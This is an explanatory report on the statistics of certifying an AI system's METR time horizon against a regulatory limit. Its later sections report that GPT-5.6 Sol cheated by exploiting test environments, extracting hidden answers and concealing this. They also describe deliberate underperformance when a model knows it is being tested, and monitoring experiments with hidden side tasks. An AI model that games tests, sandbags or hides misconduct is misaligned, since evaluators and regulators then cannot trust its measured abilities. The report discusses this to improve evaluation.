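# Certifying whether an AI system is above or below a time-horizon limit

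## What a time-horizon limit asks a tester to decide

The time horizon of an AI system is the length of task that the system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes, so a system with a 50% time horizon of 2 hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take such a person 2 hours. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit research group, proposed the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) as a way to state the capabilities of AI systems in human terms.

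Researchers have mostly used time horizons to draw a trend across many systems, but a regulator could use them to classify individual systems. If a rule imposed security, testing or reporting duties on every system with a time horizon above 8 hours, someone would have to measure a particular system and declare whether it is above or below that limit. A duty to disclose is much less demanding. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 account of how the company's researchers use AI, argues that AI companies should have to track and publish indicators of how much AI speeds up AI development. A company under that duty could publish an estimate with its margin of error, and nobody would have to decide whether the true value is above or below a limit.

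### What the number measures

METR times skilled people as they attempt a set of tasks, then has AI systems attempt the same tasks. Its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, covers more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program can score each task.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by the hours a person would need for them, not how long an AI system can run on its own. AI systems typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do, so a system with an 8-hour horizon may need far less than 8 hours for an 8-hour task. Under METR's definition, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task.

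The human hours also depend on who does the task. METR's testers are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task without prior context. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, and notes that someone who already knew the project would often be quicker.

A time horizon applies only to the kind of task used to measure it. In a note for METR on the measure's limitations, one of the main researchers behind it reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly close to those for software, while horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. If a rule limited a system's "time horizon" without naming the tasks, the tester would have to choose among several horizons.

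### The success curve

To get from a record of successes and failures to a single number, METR fits a curve that ties the chance of success to the length of the task:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for a task, and p is the probability that the AI system completes it. Fitting means choosing the values of h and b that best match the system's record. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The probability falls as tasks get longer, and the steepness b determines how quickly.

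Because the curve uses the logarithm of task length, each doubling of length lowers the odds of success by the same factor, whether from 1 hour to 2 or from 4 hours to 8. Base-2 logarithms are therefore convenient, because they measure distances in doublings.

Suppose that h is 6 hours and b is 0.6 per doubling. The system's chance of success is then 65% on 3-hour tasks, 50% on 6-hour tasks and 35% on 12-hour tasks. The same curve crosses 80% at about 1 hour 13 minutes, so the system's 80% horizon is much shorter than its 50% horizon of 6 hours. A limit in hours is therefore ambiguous unless the rule also fixes the success rate. From here on, the success rate is 50% unless another is given.

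The curve also shows roughly how small a difference the tester has to detect. On 8-hour tasks, the system with a 6-hour horizon succeeds 44% of the time, while a system exactly at an 8-hour limit succeeds, by definition, 50% of the time. If both curves are equally steep, the gap is never much wider than these 6 percentage points at any task length, and it shrinks on much shorter or much longer tasks.

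An AI system with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% time horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that, on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the estimate therefore depends on which tasks are in the set, and a tester can learn only a limited amount by repeating the same ones.

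### A measured 6 hours against a limit of 8

Suppose the limit is 8 hours, and a tester evaluates a system, fits the curve and gets 6 hours for h. This is the point estimate, the value that best fits the results of that one evaluation. Another evaluation, with other tasks of the same kind, would have produced a somewhat different value, and the tester needs a way to express how different.

Testers usually express the uncertainty in a measured time horizon as a confidence interval, which they commonly build by resampling their own data many times. In the invented case, the 95% interval runs from 3 to 12 hours. The 95% means that if the evaluation were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true horizon. Concluding that this system's horizon has a 95% chance of lying between 3 and 12 hours requires further assumptions.

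The interval is symmetric when measured in doublings, since 3 hours is one doubling below 6 hours and 12 hours is one doubling above. The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error in an estimate. If the errors follow a normal distribution on the doubling scale, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the standard error here is 1/1.96, or 0.51 doublings.

A tester who wants to show that the system is below the limit needs only the upper side of the interval, because it does no harm if the true horizon is 2 hours when the estimate is 6. The relevant figure is the one-sided 95% upper bound, which the true horizon exceeds in only 5% of repeated evaluations. This bound is 1.645 standard errors (0.84 doublings) above the estimate, at 10.7 hours.

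The same evaluation now supports two verdicts. A tester who goes by the point estimate of 6 hours clears the system, but one who requires the upper bound to be below the 8-hour limit does not, because that bound is 10.7 hours. The gap between 6 and 8 hours is 0.42 doublings, less than one standard error. If the system's true horizon were exactly 8 hours, roughly one evaluation in five would still give an estimate of 6 hours or less.

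The data are even weaker as proof that the system is above the limit, and so in the regulated class, than as proof that it is below. The one-sided lower bound is only 3.4 hours, far short of 8. Because the data do not establish either, the verdict depends on which party the law requires to prove its case.

### Two ways to be wrong

A tester who must give a verdict can wrongly declare a system below the limit (false clearance) or wrongly declare it above the limit (false classification).

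False clearance leaves a system without the safeguards that the rule was meant to impose. If harm follows, it falls largely on people who had no part in the test, such as customers, bystanders and victims of misuse. Meanwhile, the developer avoids the cost of compliance. Under false classification, the developer pays for security measures, audits and delays that the rule was never meant to impose on it. Its customers wait longer or pay more, and the regulator spends time on a system that did not need its attention.

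The mistakes also differ in how likely anyone is to find them. A developer that believes its system was wrongly classified as above the limit has a strong incentive to complain and pay for another test. Nobody has the same incentive after a false clearance, so it may not be noticed until something goes wrong, if ever.

The size of the error also matters, though the labels don't reflect it. Clearing a system is a false clearance whether its true horizon is 8 hours and 10 minutes or 16 hours, but presumably only the 16-hour case is the kind of failure the limit exists to prevent. A sensible testing method should make large errors rare and can tolerate more small ones.

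With the same data, a tester can usually make one mistake rarer only by making the other more common. A tester who goes by the point estimate would clear a system exactly at the limit about half the time. Requiring the upper bound to be below the limit cuts that to about 5%, but also rejects many systems that are truly below it, possibly including the invented one.

### Where measurement stands in December 2026

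The invented interval is narrow by current standards. The researcher writing for METR puts the historical margin of error at about a factor of two in each direction, as in the example, and says it has widened with recent models. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, METR's estimate at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The same researcher says they have no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

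Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval as 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is so high because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's set, and without tasks that a system fails, there is little evidence to limit the estimate from above. An 8-hour limit would fall inside both models' intervals, with the earlier model's point estimate below it and Opus 4.6's above.

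In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and the new values generally fell within the old intervals. This is some evidence that the intervals are reliable, but it is less reassuring for a regulator, because an estimate can stay inside an interval of 3 to 12 hours and still cross an 8-hour limit.

Two more problems arose in 2026. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, to its results on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and found that the result depended heavily on how the testers detected and treated cheating. The model cheated, for example, by packing exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model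 it had evaluated with the same basic agent software.

On 20 November 2026, METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks with an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, the update includes tasks far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but AI systems did less well at work that calls for judgment. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI systems designed for them useful, although newer models had moved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar".

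The same summary gives a doubling time of four months for METR's earlier plot, while the researcher's note for METR gives six to seven months for the long-run trend. At four months per doubling, the time horizon of the best available systems would grow from 6 hours to 8 in about seven weeks.

A limit depends on the horizons of individual systems, which are less certain than the trend. METR treats the human working time of each task as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on 29 November, treats those times as uncertain and finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between one person and another, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would leave the slope of the trend unchanged, because it affects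 every horizon by the same factor, but it would put the invented system anywhere from 2.6 to 13.8 hours.

The choice of tasks can matter even more. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its AI agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If success falls steadily with length, the 50% horizon on that work is under four hours. Yet *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) cites an estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest available systems on tasks like METR's. That estimate is extrapolated from Anthropic's internal index of capability, so it deserves less weight than a measured horizon.

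Naam takes the gap as proof that the benchmark charts mislead. He estimates that, at an 80% success rate, such extrapolations imply horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data show, even after he adjusts the internal figure upward for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks. Naam acknowledges that an expert in a field can work up to ten times faster than METR's newcomers, so part of the gap may come from whose working times are used. Whoever is right about the charts, if a rule with an 8-hour limit did not specify the tasks and the people who set the human times, a developer and a regulator could test the same system, make no statistical error and reach opposite verdicts.

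## Estimating the horizon and its margin of error

Even after a rule names the tasks and the people who set the human times, a tester must still make many choices to turn the raw results into an estimate, such as 6 hours with an interval from 3 to 12. This section starts with METR's method because METR publishes its code and data, and other researchers have reworked them.

### From runs to a point estimate

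METR has each AI system attempt each task six times. Each attempt, called a run, lasts until the system finishes or uses up its allowance of time and text. A program marks the run as a pass or a fail, and reviewers then check for cheating and change scores where necessary. If a system passes four of its six runs at a task, its observed success rate on that task is 67%.

The tasks come in families, which are groups of similar tasks whose results tend to be correlated. METR's set has about 230 tasks in about 80 families, and the largest families contain 20. Twenty variations on one problem carry less information than twenty unrelated problems, so METR gives each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. In a family of 16, each task has a weight of one quarter, and the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks. This is a compromise between equal weights,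 which would make the family count as much as 16 unrelated tasks, and weights of 1/n, which would make it count as much as one. Alexander Barry found in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a March 2026 research note for METR, that dropping the weights changes time horizons by less than 10%.

The tester then fits the success curve by finding the values of h and b that give the highest value of

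L = Σ w [s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)]

The sum runs over all tasks. For each task, w is the weight, s is the observed success rate and p is the chance of success that the curve predicts from the task's length. L is higher when the predictions are close to the results, and predictions that are nearly certain but wrong lower it the most. A failed run lowers L by 0.69 if the curve predicted a 50% chance of success, but by 6.9 if it predicted 99.9%. A few failures on trivial tasks can therefore move the whole curve.

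### The hierarchical bootstrap

The direct way to find the margin of error would be to repeat the evaluation with new tasks, but those are expensive. The bootstrap is a cheap substitute, in which the tester draws new data sets at random from the existing one and repeats the calculation on each. METR's version is hierarchical, because it draws at three levels:

1. Draw families at random until there are as many as in the original set, allowing the same family to come up more than once.
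2. Within each of those families, draw tasks in the same way.
3. Within each of those tasks, draw runs in the same way.
4. Recompute the weights, fit a new curve and record its 50% horizon.

With 80 families, a typical resample leaves out about 29 and includes others two or three times. After, say, 1,000 resamples, the tester sorts the resulting horizons. The middle 95% form the 95% interval, and the value that only 5% of the horizons exceed is the one-sided upper bound.

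Drawing families first keeps similar tasks together. If the tester drew individual tasks from the whole pool, nearly every resample would include part of every large family. The estimates would then vary too little, and the interval would be too narrow.

The resulting interval describes how much the estimate might change with new tasks. It overstates how much the estimate would change if someone repeated the same tasks, as METR pointed out in January 2026 when it moved its evaluations to different software. METR ran its original tasks with both the old and the new software, and Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 289 minutes with the old and 270 with the new. That difference is small compared with the interval, which ran from under 2 hours to over 20. If two tests use the same tasks, their agreement is therefore weak evidence.

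The choice of software can still matter near a limit. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR estimated a horizon of 122 minutes with one kind of software and 164 minutes with the other, a difference of 34%. An increase of that size would raise the invented system's estimate from 6 hours to just over 8. On the larger task set that METR introduced at the same time, it ran three AI systems with both kinds of software, and each system's two estimates differed by at most three minutes.

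### Why the interval is lopsided near the longest tasks

If a system can do most of the longest tasks in the set, only a few failures keep the estimate from being higher. Some resamples leave those failures out, so the curve is still above 50% at the longest task. The software then extends the curve past the data until it reaches 50%, perhaps at 40 or 60 hours. Errors on the low side are smaller because the set contains plenty of shorter tasks.

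A shallower curve widens the margin of error. If a resample raises the success rate near the 50% point by 5 percentage points, the estimated horizon rises by 26% when the curve's steepness is 0.6 per doubling of task length, and by 59% when it is 0.3.

Adding long tasks can narrow the interval, as it did for Claude Opus 4.5. On METR's original set of 170 tasks, the upper end of the model's interval was 4.4 times the point estimate, and the lower end was the point estimate divided by 2.6. METR thought the upper end, more than 20 hours, was probably noise from limited test data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. In January 2026, METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and increased the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper end fell to 2.3 times the new point estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes. The new interval,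 from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes, is almost the same as the invented one.

The improvement did not last, because the next system was stronger. Lee's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 has an upper end of 66 hours, which is 5.5 times the point estimate. No task in METR's set was longer than 30 hours, so the 66 hours came from extending a curve to more than twice the length of any task the system attempted.

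This hurts a developer seeking clearance, because clearance depends on the upper side of the interval. It also means a tester can't simply add 1.645 standard errors to the estimate, since that shortcut assumes errors are symmetric in doublings. The tester should take the upper bound directly from the sorted resamples.

### What the interval leaves out

The bootstrap repeats one calculation on many versions of the data, so it cannot reveal a mistake in the calculation. METR found such a mistake in early 2026. Its software maximised L minus a penalty proportional to b², instead of L alone. Statisticians often use such a penalty, called regularisation, to prevent extreme fits, but here it made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong system's results come mostly from tasks shorter than its horizon, and a shallower curve through those results reaches 50% at a longer task length, so its estimated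 horizon was too long.

METR corrected the mistake on 3 March 2026, lowering the 50% horizons of recent AI systems by up to 20%. A 20% correction would take a system measured at 9 hours down to 7.2 hours, moving it from above an 8-hour limit to below it without any new runs.

The choice of a logistic curve also affects the estimate. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, yet AI systems occasionally fail even those. Fitting penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so these failures make the best-fitting curve shallower. Barry tested the effect by altering Claude Opus 4.6's record so that the system passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The altered record was strictly better, but the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A regulator would struggle to defend a method under which a system can get closer to clearance by doing better on easy tasks.

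Barry then tried eleven other ways to predict success rate from task length. Some capped the chance of success just below 100%, and others assumed no particular formula. For recent AI systems, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%.

To see which curves predict best, Barry left out one task family at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and compared its predictions with the results for the missing family. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every AI system predicted best. Estimating a separate steepness for each system apparently added enough noise to make the predictions worse. But several quite different curves predicted about as well as METR's, so the data are not enough to tell which shape is correct.

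The choice of tasks had an even larger effect on Opus 4.6. About 15% of METR's tasks (34 tasks) are public, so an AI system could have been trained on them. When Barry used only the private tasks, most systems' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. That change would have moved Opus 4.6 from above an 8-hour limit to below it.

Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86% of its runs on four of them, while Opus 4.5 succeeded in between 0 and 50%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry thinks the scores are legitimate. If he is right, the drop shows how much a few tasks can contribute to an estimate of 12 hours.

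Barry considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any choice of analysis, and finds that reasonable alternative analyses generally give estimates within METR's intervals. This is a fair defence of the intervals, but it doesn't justify a verdict on whether a system is above or below an 8-hour limit.

### Noise in the human times

METR treats each task's human time as exact, but that time is the geometric mean of a few successful attempts or, where METR has no usable attempts, a researcher's estimate. Most long tasks have only an estimate. When METR enlarged its task set in January, it had human measurements for only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more.

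Barry measured how noisy these times are by comparing repeated attempts at the same tasks, and by comparing estimates with later attempts. About 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four.

These errors do not cancel out at the top of the range. Some tasks have the longest recorded times only because someone overestimated how long they take. An AI system that solves a task recorded as 20 hours may have solved one that actually takes 8, in which case its estimated horizon is too long. When Barry capped every recorded time at 8 hours, the 50% horizons of recent systems fell by 10 to 15%.

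Barry also tried simulation-extrapolation, a method that adds noise to data to estimate what the result would be without any. It works in four steps:

1. Make 200 copies of the data and multiply the human times by random errors. The variance of the added noise is λ times that of the noise already in the data.
2. Fit the success curve to every copy and compare the new horizons with the original one.
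3. Repeat this for several values of λ and fit the relation (new horizon / original horizon) = exp(cλ), where c measures how quickly noise inflates the horizon.
4. Set λ to −1, which stands for removing all the noise. The corrected horizon is the original multiplied by exp(−c).

For Opus 4.6, the corrected horizon is 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the original. Barry repeated the correction with other curves and without the public tasks:

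| Curve | All tasks | Private tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate steepness for each AI system | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
| Logistic, same steepness for all AI systems | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |
| Weibull (a curve from the study of survival times) | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |

All eight values are below 8 hours, although the published estimate is about 12. The eight values are rough because the last step of the method extends a trend to where there is no data. When Barry added as much noise as the data already contained, 95% of the results fell between no change and an increase of 150%. Barry cannot rule out a true correction anywhere from 0 to 60%.

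Another problem with the human times makes horizons too short. METR averages only the times of successful attempts. ErnestScribbler finds that counting failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%, which would put the invented system between 7.7 and 8.8 hours. ErnestScribbler also finds that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widens the confidence intervals by 14%. If the invented system's interval, measured in doublings, widens by the same amount, its upper bound rises from 10.7 hours to 11.6.

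Another possible bias is that stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler could not test for this, and no one outside METR can until it releases more data.

### When longer tasks are not harder

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, took up Barry's finding about steepness and reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Their baseline is the logistic curve with the same steepness for every system:

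log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t

Here a is the ability of one AI system, and b is the same for all 26 systems. The horizon is the task length t at which the right-hand side equals zero. Like METR's curve, the formula assumes that each doubling of length makes a task harder by the same amount.

Nguyen and Fithian relaxed that assumption by replacing log₂ t with f(log₂ t), where f converts human time into difficulty for AI systems. The function is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined polynomial pieces, and has the same shape for every system. They required only that it never fall as tasks get longer.

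They built a second model using item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and questions' difficulty together. In this model, a task's difficulty is the average for tasks of its length, given by the function f, plus one deviation for the task's family and another for the task itself. The family deviation serves the same purpose as METR's square-root weights, and a further term accounts for how repeat runs at the same task tend to agree.

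Nguyen and Fithian compared the models by dividing the 79 task families into five groups, then holding out each group in turn and predicting its results with models fitted to the other four. Dividing by family kept near-copies of the test tasks out of the fitting data. They scored the predictions with four formulas and three ways of weighting tasks, which made 12 comparisons. Both new models scored better than the baseline on all 12, and the baseline scored better than METR's original method on 11.

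For most individual AI systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero. Much of the overall improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the baseline and the two new models give nearly the same curve, so the choice among them would hardly matter for an 8-hour limit.

It would affect a much lower limit. The fitted f is almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so longer tasks in that range are barely harder for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

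If a rule set its limit at 10 minutes, systems with horizons of 4 and 15 minutes would fall on opposite sides, even though their success rates differ little at any task length. The measurement would also be imprecise, because the error in the horizon, in doublings, is roughly the error in ability divided by the slope of f. Where f rises one-fifth as fast as elsewhere, the error is five times as large.

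METR's intervals don't show this because they assume a straight line, which gives them an ordinary width. For some of the systems in this range, Nguyen and Fithian's estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. A regulator who needed a low limit would do better to move it out of the flat stretch or set it on the ability scale. Ability is a sound measure in its own right, since the abilities from the item-response model, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost exactly.

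Nguyen and Fithian also warn that nobody knows the shape of f for tasks longer than 30 hours, where there could be another flat stretch. METR's November 2026 update adds tasks well beyond the old range, and Newsroom America describes the human times for these tasks as estimates, so the noise that Barry found could grow. In three appendices on the update's statistical methods, Kinniment and colleagues cover estimating task difficulty, diagnostics for time horizons and a modelling method called MCI. A certificate using the enlarged task set would have to specify the statistical model as well as the tasks.

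### A typical task or the average over tasks

Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so "80% success on 2-hour tasks" could mean either an 80% chance of success on a 2-hour task of typical difficulty or an 80% success rate across 2-hour tasks picked at random. Moss (2026) draws this distinction in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, another item-response analysis, and argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

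An example shows why the two differ. Suppose that a third of tasks of a given length are typical, a third are easier, with nine times the odds of success, and a third are harder, with one-ninth of the odds. If a system has an 80% chance of success on the typical tasks, it has a 97% chance on the easier ones and a 31% chance on the harder ones. Its average is 69%. To average 80%, it would need shorter tasks, so its horizon for randomly picked tasks is shorter than its horizon for typical ones.

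In this example, the difference disappears at 50%, because the chances are 90%, 50% and 10%, which average 50%. Moss's criticism therefore matters little for a limit set at 50% success, as long as easy and hard tasks are spread evenly around the typical one.

It is less clear which of the two METR's method estimates. Moss takes METR's figure to be roughly the horizon for typical tasks. But METR fits a single curve to all of a system's results, with no separate term for each task's difficulty, so its figure should be closer to the average over tasks, which is how Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon. A rule that sets its limit at 80% success should state which of the two it means. METR says that an accurate estimate at 99% would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and would be much more sensitive to broken tasks.

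### What to fix before the test

Depending on the tasks, the curve and the treatment of noise, the same runs by Claude Opus 4.6 give a horizon of anywhere from about 5 to 12 hours. A tester who makes those choices after seeing the results can choose the verdict. A certificate should therefore refer to a written plan, dated before the first run, that settles at least these points:

- the exact version of the task set, including whether public tasks count
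- the software that runs the AI system, the number of runs per task, the allowance of time and text per run, and the treatment of broken or dishonest runs
- the source of each human time, and whether failed human attempts count
- the grouping of tasks into families, and their weights
- the shape of the curve, whether its steepness is common to all AI systems, any penalty term, and the code that does the fitting
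- the success rate, and whether it applies to typical tasks or to the average over tasks
- the levels of the bootstrap, the number of resamples, and the rule for reading off the upper bound
- what happens to the certificate if someone later finds an error like the one that METR corrected in March 2026

The plan also needs a rule for resamples in which the curve never falls to 50%. These should count as above the limit. They suggest a very long horizon, so dropping them would make the upper bound too low.

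An estimate can be unusable even when the test was carefully planned. The clearest warning sign is a limit close to the length of the longest tasks. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable on a set whose longest tasks take up to 30 hours. By the same proportion, an 8-hour limit would require tasks of at least 15 hours. Two other warning signs are a curve that is almost flat at the limit and an upper bound beyond the longest task, since that bound comes from extending the curve rather than from any run. The tester should also repeat the calculation without each task family in turn. If leaving out a single family changes the verdict, the test needs more tasks before anyone signs a certificate.

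## Whether the measured horizon is too low or too high

The invented system's interval of 3 to 12 hours covers only random error, which comes from the particular tasks in the set. Adding tasks reduces that error but not bias, which pushes every result in the same direction. If the tester used four times as many independent tasks and again measured 6 hours, the standard error would halve and the upper bound would fall from 10.7 hours to about 8. But if poor software had held the system back throughout, the larger test would still underestimate its horizon by the same amount, with a narrower interval.

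A bias of 0.42 doublings, or 33%, is enough to turn 6 hours into 8. Several features of current tests could plausibly cause a bias that large, though not all in the same direction.

### Weak scaffolds, short budgets and false failures

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a system did in a test and what it could do with better tools, prompting or effort. Some of it can come from the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, returns the results of its actions and lets it continue. METR mostly uses two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. Before each step in Triframe, one copy of the model advises on strategy, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned their programming scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, to their own models.

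In February, METR (2026) tested whether the companies' own products produce longer horizons and found no statistically significant difference. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, then compared the horizons with existing measurements of Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. Claude Code gave the longer horizon in 50.7% of bootstrap resamples. Codex did so in only 14.5%, so if anything it did worse than Triframe. Earlier trials with three other models had also shown no major improvement.

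This is good evidence that METR's scaffolds are not obviously weak, but it does not set an upper limit on the gap. If the difference between the two Opus 4.5 estimates had a standard error of 0.3 doublings, a true advantage of half a doubling for Claude Code would be barely consistent with the data. The products were also at a disadvantage because people normally use them interactively and check the work along the way. These runs had no user, and GPT-5 in Codex ended many of them by offering further help.

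A system can also run out of tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. In METR's comparison, Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 had 16 million. To check whether these budgets were enough, the researcher plotted scores against tokens used, counting runs still unfinished at each token count as failures. If the plot levels off well before the budget ends, more tokens would probably add little. The plot for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off, so the researcher repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, and the horizon barely changed.

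Some failures have nothing to do with ability. When the researcher read the records of tasks on which Claude Code or Codex had done unusually badly, he or she found that the scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. Correcting such mistakes raises the estimate, but a tester who checked only for wrongly failed runs, and not for wrongly passed ones, would bias it too high.

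Even a carefully measured horizon can become too low later, when the developer or its customers find better prompts, build new tools or train the same model further. METR's researcher thought OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex variant might be much better than GPT-5 at using Codex, but doubted that it would more than double the horizon. That is an informed guess. A doubling would raise the invented system's horizon from 6 hours to 12. The nearest measured figure is the 34% gap between METR's two software setups for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

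### Deliberate underperformance

A model may also perform below its ability in a test. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI systems are typically aware when they are being tested, and they behave better in tests. METR raises the possibility that capable models will moderate their performance in other evaluations too. A better scaffold or a larger budget would not correct this shortfall, because it does not come from a lack of tools or tokens.

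Testers can look for signs of deliberate underperformance in a model's actions and written reasoning. METR uses automated monitors to catch both this and cheating. In one of its experiments, AI agents attempted a second, unrelated task alongside an ordinary one while another model monitored their actions. The accuracy of detection depended on the relative strength of the agent and the monitor. This matters for certification because someone testing the strongest available system may have only weaker models to monitor it.

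Testers can also train a copy of the model briefly on correct solutions. If its score jumps after very little training, it probably had the ability already. This inference is uncertain because training also teaches new skills. The method requires deeper access to the model than an ordinary customer has.

A lack of visible misconduct does not show that the measured horizon is accurate. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found substantial awareness of the test environment, along with overt cheating and concealment. METR was somewhat reassured, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught this behaviour and would probably catch worse. It would be more concerned if later models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection.

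### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The same evaluation produced the clearest recent case in which a scoring rule determined the horizon. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to get a better score. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon under three treatments of such runs:

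| Cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Do the data prove it is above 8 hours? | Side of a 24-hour limit, by point estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No | Below |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes | Above |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Unclear | Above |

At an 8-hour limit, the point estimate is above the limit in every row, but the treatment of cheating matters if the regulator has to prove that the system belongs in the regulated class. The proof fails if cheating is scored as failure, because the one-sided lower bound is then near 6 hours, but it succeeds if those runs are discarded, because even the lower end of the two-sided interval is then 13 hours. At a 24-hour limit, the verdict of a tester who goes by the point estimate would depend on how cheating is treated. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats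 so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The highest figure is nearly seven full-time working weeks.

Scoring cheating runs as failures is METR's standard method, and it is probably the best of the three for a fixed task set. It can still underestimate the horizon, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to solve the task honestly. Scoring the runs as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding them pushes the measured horizon up if the model cheats mainly on tasks that are too hard for it, because those runs would likely have been failures without the cheating. Discarding runs also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours.

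METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading systems, but it based this on the long-run trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Such evidence may be adequate for a broad assessment of risk, but it could not show whether a system is above or below an 8-hour limit.

A certifier would do better to repair the exploited tasks and run them again. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions also affect how often a model cheats, so the new instructions should state plainly what the task forbids. If the model then succeeds without cheating, the first estimate was too low. The certifier has no sound basis for issuing a certificate until the rerun is finished.

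### What clean tasks leave out

A horizon of 6 hours could instead overstate what the system can do in ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and a program can check the results. Lee contrasts them with workplaces where tasks depend on one another, goals change partway through and people may disagree about whether the finished work is good.

Witkin bases part of his criticism in *Against the METR graph* on differences between METR's tasks and real work that METR's own paper lists. The tasks involve no other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and very few punish mistakes. METR's scaffold comparison shows why scarcity matters. One task limited the number of queries to a function, and in several runs Opus 4.5 in Claude Code used up most of them with an automated script that failed to print the results. A test with more tasks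 of this kind might give a shorter horizon. Witkin concludes that METR's benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. A certifier doesn't need to answer that question, but the differences he cites are relevant to what a limit would capture.

METR accepts much of the criticism. It reports that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. The METR researcher who wrote about the measure's limitations gives a reason to expect this. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, and they can use any task that a program can score. Models therefore get extensive practice on work that resembles the test. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models also did worse than people at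 scoring philosophical arguments, where no program can supply the right answer.

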